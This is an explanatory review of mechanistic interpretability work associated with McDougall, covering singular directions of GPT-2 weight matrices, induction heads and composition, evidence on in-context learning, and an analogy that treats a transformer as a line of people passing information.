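McDougall tells interpretability researchers that the singular directions of transformer weights are highly interpretable. He relied on a 2022 study by Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the AI company Conjecture. They computed the SVD of OV matrices and MLP weights in GPT-2 models, then multiplied each singular direction by the unembedding to see which tokens scored highest. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) still cites them for this technique.

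In one late head of GPT-2 medium, separate directions favoured words about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. In another head, fire and ice were at opposite ends of one direction. Random matrices produced no such themes.

Millidge and Black then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, with a second prompt to check each label. About 70–80% of the directions counted as interpretable, though they warned that GPT-3 tended to give meanings to directions that had none. They also spent about six hours labelling 960 directions in GPT-2 medium by hand. They judged that the first direction was usually meaningless and that later ones became less clear, whereas GPT-3's labels showed no decline over the first 30. With both methods, they found more interpretable directions in later layers.

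The study also tested whether the model used the directions. Removing the "fire" direction from a head made the model less likely to write "fire" where that was the expected word, and removing other directions had less effect. But removing a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. The technique also failed on QK matrices, perhaps because they often deal with grammar and position more than meaning. The study supports McDougall's claim for OV and MLP weights, mainly in later layers, but not for transformer weights in general.

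### Objections to reading singular directions

One reader objected that nearly equal singular values leave the directions almost undetermined. The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 0.99) has singular values 1.01 and 0.99 and input directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Changing each entry by 0.01, to give rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1), leaves the singular values the same but turns the input directions by 45°. The reader thought the study's plot showed many nearly equal values, in which case only the space spanned by the corresponding directions would be meaningful.

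The authors agreed with the mathematics but said their plot was misleading. A head's OV matrix in GPT-2 medium has rank 64, and the drop to zero after the 64th singular value had made the first 64 look equal. In a new plot, the values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, with no two very close together. If they start near 10, as the reader had estimated, neighbouring values differ by about 4% on average. The reply is most convincing for the first few directions, where the gaps are largest. Near 0.6, a 4% gap is only about 0.02, so a much smaller change to the matrix could mix the directions.

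Other readers pointed out that SVD can't return more directions than the rank of the matrix, while a model may store many more features than it has dimensions (superposition). Such features can't all be orthogonal. Suppose a matrix reads and writes two features equally strongly, along directions a and b that are 60° apart. Its singular directions lie along a + b and a − b, and neither is a feature. The authors accepted that SVD would miss some features, but suggested that if a model stores related features close together, a singular direction may be a useful average of them. In this example, the first singular direction, a + b, is the average of the two features and lies 30° from each.

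The only comment on McDougall's own post is a long one about the limitations of SVD. The commenter says that SVD ignores any special role of a weight matrix's rows and columns, extends poorly to arrays with more than two dimensions, and returns an answer even when it is the wrong tool, with no warning. It also doesn't find clusters. If half the data vary mainly in one set of dimensions and half in another, the variance of the combined data can be the same in every direction, so principal component analysis can't separate the groups. The commenter proposes a different method, still under development, that picked out one of the groups in an experiment.

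### Later tests

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) reports a more controlled test on QK matrices, where Millidge and Black had no success. In a QK matrix, both sets of directions read from the residual stream. The u's read the receiving position r, the v's read the source s, and the attention score is the sum of σ(r · u)(v · s) over the parts.

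The researchers first built a toy model whose features they could see directly. Each token was a sum of features, and the model learned to recover the features from the token while an attention head learned to attend whenever one chosen feature was present at the receiving position and another at the source. With 20 features in 10 dimensions and one chosen pair, the QK matrix developed a single large singular value, whose two directions matched the two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions, all 20 chosen pairs matched. In a test with four pairs and five random starts, the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for orthogonal ones) was at least 0.997 for every feature.

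Training achieved this partly by moving the features. The features the head used became orthogonal to the rest, since overlapping features are harder to recover. When Franco and colleagues instead froze the features, with the same uneven spread they had measured in GPT-2, the mean similarity stayed above 0.75. A similarity of 0.75 is still an angle of 41°, so a singular direction may be only a rough guide to a feature. When they gave some heads more pairs than dimensions, those heads kept separate directions for the most important pairs and grouped the least important ones on the smallest singular value, which partly answers the objection about superposition.

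Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so the researchers tested the prediction that, if features align with singular directions, a few terms of the sum should account for most of an attention score. They examined heads that help GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, a small open model, complete sentences in which Simon and Andrew are at work and Simon decides to give a basketball to someone. In Pythia, one to four of a head's 64 terms were typically enough to reach a token's score relative to the average of the others. This count can make the scores look sparser than they are, because one large positive term can exceed a total that includes negative terms. But a separate measure of sparsity also improved during training, and the effect disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the directions and kept the singular values.

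The largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values. A term with a small σ can still be large if the tokens have large components along its directions. McDougall's advice to look first at the largest singular values can therefore miss the largest terms, at least when the aim is to explain what a head does with a particular text.

These results concern which directions a head uses, but a person may still be unable to say what those directions mean. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) searched for a small set of singular directions that kept a model's predictions close to the original, as measured by KL divergence. They found several functions within single heads, and could shift predictions between "he" and "she" by changing the strength of certain directions. Other directions remained hard to interpret.

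A short label can also be incomplete. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that links images and text. They criticised earlier work for describing singular directions by their nearest words, because a direction for a red apple might be labelled only "red" or "apple". They instead described each direction as a weighted mixture of concepts, such as one that combined late December, winter clothing and bare trees.

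In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) automatically labelled the top three singular directions of every attention head in Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. Many of the labels scored zero when tested on new text. The researchers warned that even a high score doesn't prove a direction is meaningful, because automated labelling can produce plausible explanations for random features. The same caution applies to GPT-3's labels from 2022. Cho and colleagues got stronger evidence by removing one part of a QK matrix that seemed to link holiday words with seasonal events, which weakened the head's attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween".

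## Induction heads and the transformer analogy

If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. It can do this because, by a transformer's second layer, the vector at each position already contains what earlier heads wrote there. McDougall's example in *Induction heads—illustrated* is the first and last name of someone who never appears in the training data, so the model can't have memorised the pair. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) first described these heads in small models without MLPs.

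### One head leaves a mark for another

A head's QK matrix is the product of two smaller matrices. One turns the vector at the receiving position into a query, and the other turns the vector at each source position into a key. The attention score is their dot product. The OV matrix similarly turns each source vector into a shorter one, called a value, and then writes the result at the receiving position.

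In a made-up example, a transformer reads the text "Ann Lee met Ann", preceded by a start marker. Its residual stream has separate blocks of entries for the token itself, the previous token and the prediction. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token into the previous-token block. The previous-token block at "Lee" then contains "Ann".

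In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Ann" uses the token "Ann" as its query and takes its keys from the previous-token blocks. Only "Lee" matches, because the token before it is "Ann". If a match scores 6 and everything else scores 0, "Lee" gets a weight of 0.990 and the other four positions get about 0.002 each. The OV matrix then copies the token "Lee" into the prediction block at the second "Ann". This is K-composition, because the output of the previous-token head feeds the keys of the induction head.

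Separate blocks preserve the order of the two tokens. If both tokens shared the same three entries, for Ann, Lee and met, the vector at "Lee" would be (1, 1, 0). The vector at "Ann" in the phrase "Lee Ann" would be identical, and the induction head would copy "Ann" as strongly as "Lee". In a real model, the blocks are subspaces, sets of directions that need not line up with individual entries. The QK matrix reads the subspace with the mark, and the OV matrix reads the one with the token.

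McDougall also draws a variant that uses Q-composition, in which the earlier head feeds the later head's query. From the second "Ann", the earlier head attends to the first "Ann" and copies its position, 1 (the start marker is 0). The later head uses this to attend to the next position, 2, which holds "Lee". McDougall says these heads seem to form less easily because the model has to move positional information between tokens and do arithmetic on it. Some architectures also prevent this mechanism by adding positions only to the inputs for queries and keys. The values then don't contain positions, so no head can copy them to other tokens. A model might recover the positions from other information, but McDougall knew of no evidence that induction heads form this way.

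Real models have less room than this example suggests. In GPT-2 small, a head must pass everything it copies through 64 dimensions. *How do induction heads actually work in transformers*, a LessWrong post, argues that copying any B after any A would therefore take surprisingly efficient compression. The post tests a two-layer model on random sequences containing AB and a later A, then shuffles the earlier tokens to measure how much the pair helped. The pair raised the odds of B for almost every token, but by very different amounts. It also raised the odds of tokens similar to B, by roughly half as much, which suggests that the copy is approximate.

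### Readers and a teaching page

McDougall had doubted that the induction heads post could stand alone, but at least one LessWrong reader thought it did. That reader had already read the original paper, watched a video and seen the finished diagram, but needed the step-by-step version to get a feel for subspaces and composition. Another reader understood the algorithm after a few minutes with the diagram and finally saw why GPT models are so good at repetition.

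A third reader said the diagram had clarified K-composition, and concluded that induction heads come from composition rather than from having two layers. But composition needs at least two layers, since heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't use one another's output.

*Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024), a teaching page from David Bau's lab at Northeastern University, recommends McDougall's walkthrough as a key resource. The page's informal summary contains a mistake that his diagram would prevent. It describes the previous-token head as searching for an earlier "cat" and recalling that "sat" followed it. In the circuit, that head attends only one position back, and the induction head finds the earlier "cat".

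### How much do induction heads explain?

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions, without changing its weights. In January 2023, McDougall wrote that there was some evidence that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. He was repeating, almost word for word, a hypothesis from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, March 2022).

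Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss, or average surprisal, at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. This measure improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. In small models, they could also remove heads and observe the effect. They rated their evidence as medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

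The claim also involves a change in the definition of "induction head". *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a LessWrong post from March 2023, describes this as a common problem. Elhage and colleagues described a mechanism, while Olsson and colleagues counted any head that continues repeated random sequences. McDougall's diagram shows the mechanism, but his remark about large models relies on heads that researchers identified by their behaviour. Those heads may use a different mechanism and may do other things on ordinary text.

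Later work distinguished few-shot learning from other in-context learning. In few-shot learning, a prompt contains several examples of a task, such as translation, and the model has to complete another. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which produce a compact representation of the task. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it much more.

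On the 2022 loss measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the gap shrank with size. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, and that none changed the other way. Induction may therefore help a model learn the function-vector mechanism that later replaces it.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three more models. In those models, removing induction heads had a larger effect on tokens later in the text. Induction heads can also be essential when the task is to predict repeated structure. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on artificial sequences,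 while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. McDougall's remark fairly reflected the evidence in 2023, but it no longer holds for few-shot learning.

His diagram also covers only one kind of copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token induction heads, which copy text piece by piece, from concept induction heads, which copy the meanings of whole words. To find the concept heads, they inserted a head's output into a new context and checked whether it made the later parts of a word more likely, as well as the first. A head that carries the meaning of "cardinals" should make both "card" and "inals" more likely.

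Removing token heads from Meta's Llama-2-7b ruined its ability to copy nonsense, and removing concept heads ruined its ability to translate and produce synonyms. The model could still copy English words after losing either kind. Without its main token heads, it paraphrased passages it would otherwise have repeated exactly. A newer Llama model rewrote a loop in code as an equivalent one-line expression.

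McDougall's example has only one earlier A, so it doesn't show what happens when A has had several successors. The made-up head above would split its attention evenly among them. Saanum (2025) found that some real heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B attend more to the latest successor and others to the earliest, and that for some heads, attention also depends on what came before A.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude Haiku 3.5, an older Anthropic model. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers could copy after looser matches. In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. It differed from an ordinary induction head only in its QK matrix, which matched the "ee" sounds in the two words, and it copied the line break in the usual way.

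The study also found K-composition outside induction. In a text about Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". This attention depended on information about Zambia that an earlier head had written at that position, not on the word "a" alone. The later head responds to places that don't belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

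### A line of people guessing words

*An Analogy for Understanding Transformers* describes a line of people who each hold a word. Each person knows their own word and position, can't see anyone else, and tries to guess the word held by the person in front. They can question everyone behind them, but the people in front can't hear them.

| Transformer | Line of people |
|---|---|
| Residual stream vector at one position | What one person knows at that moment |
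| Query | The question a person asks everyone behind |
| Key | The information that determines who answers |
| Value | The content of an answer |
| MLP layer | Each person's private thinking and recall of facts |
| Unembedding | Each person's final guess |

In the analogy, training makes people better at thinking and at asking and answering questions. To perform induction, everyone first asks the person directly behind them for their word, so Lee learns that Ann is behind Lee. The second Ann then asks who stands directly in front of an Ann, and Lee answers "Lee".

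McDougall's harder example is "John and Mary went to the shops, John gave a bag to Mary". The person holding the last "to" has to guess "Mary", the indirect object. McDougall suggests working backwards from the fact that the right name is the one that appears only once. The person holding the second "John" can easily discover that the name is repeated, because the person holding the first "John" stands behind them.

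The second John asks whether anyone behind has the same word, and the first John replies with his position. The person holding "to" asks about repeated names, and the second John passes on both positions. Finally, the person holding "to" asks anyone not at those positions for a name, and Mary answers.

A made-up example shows why the warning matters. Suppose the final question gives each name a score of 5 and each of the other ten tokens, including the comma, a score of 0. Without the warning, the two Johns together get 65% of the attention and Mary 33%, so the model would favour the wrong name. If the warning lowers both Johns' scores to 0, Mary gets 93%.

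Researchers call the heads that deliver the warning "S-inhibition heads" and those that copy the answer "name-mover heads". The warning changes the name-mover heads' query, so this is Q-composition, which is evidently not rare in every circuit. McDougall leaves out several parts of the real circuit in GPT-2 small, including backup name-mover heads, suppression of the repeated word itself instead of its positions, and induction heads, which here send their output to the S-inhibition heads.

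The analogy also helps explain experiments. In activation patching, a researcher replaces activity in one run of a model with activity from another. In the line, this means replacing a person with their counterpart from a different sentence. Suppose the second half of the other sentence is "Mary gave a bag to". If its second Mary replaces the second John after she has asked about repeats, she will warn "to" about Mary, and the guess should change to "John".

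### Where the analogy fails

McDougall concedes that layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before a layer reads it, has no real counterpart in the analogy. He considers comparing it to lowering the volume of people's thoughts but finds this a stretch. The omission matters little because the operation treats each position separately and moves no information between positions.

Superposition is a more serious problem, because features that outnumber the dimensions have to overlap. For example, a plane can hold three features as directions 120° apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, each of the other two has a reading of −0.5, which a ReLU removes. But when two are active together, each one's reading falls to 0.5, so the scheme works best for features that rarely occur together. McDougall points out that a neuron may therefore stand for several unrelated concepts, such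 as cat faces and cars, which doesn't resemble a recognisable human thought.

A head can also have several unrelated jobs. A reader of the induction heads post asked whether each head had a single function, and the reply was that it need not. Luger and colleagues later found a clear example in a head that links the two parts of a year such as 1776, joins pieces of long words, and helps track the width of a line.

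McDougall also warns that the analogy doesn't make interpretability easy. In the analogy, GPT-2 small has 12 rounds of 12 questions, most of them irrelevant to any given task, and the people effectively speak a foreign language. A researcher can often see who answers whom without knowing what they said.

The analogy is misleading about the answers. McDougall lets people choose what to say after they hear a question, but within one head, the query affects only how much weight a position's value receives, not the value itself. Elhage and colleagues show that in a one-layer model, a single head that uses an earlier "keep" to promote both "in mind" and "at bay" must also promote "in bay" and "at mind". A person holding "keep" could tell "in" to expect "mind" and "at" to expect "bay", but the head sends both the same information. Different heads can send different information from the same position.

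Standard attention weights add up to 1, so someone must answer every question, even if only the person who asked it. Each person's influence also depends on everyone else's scores. In the shopping example, Mary's share rose from 33% to 93% although her own score stayed at 5. Elhage and colleagues report that when an induction head finds no match, it attends to the first token and does nothing. This works because the value at that position is small, like an answer with almost no content.
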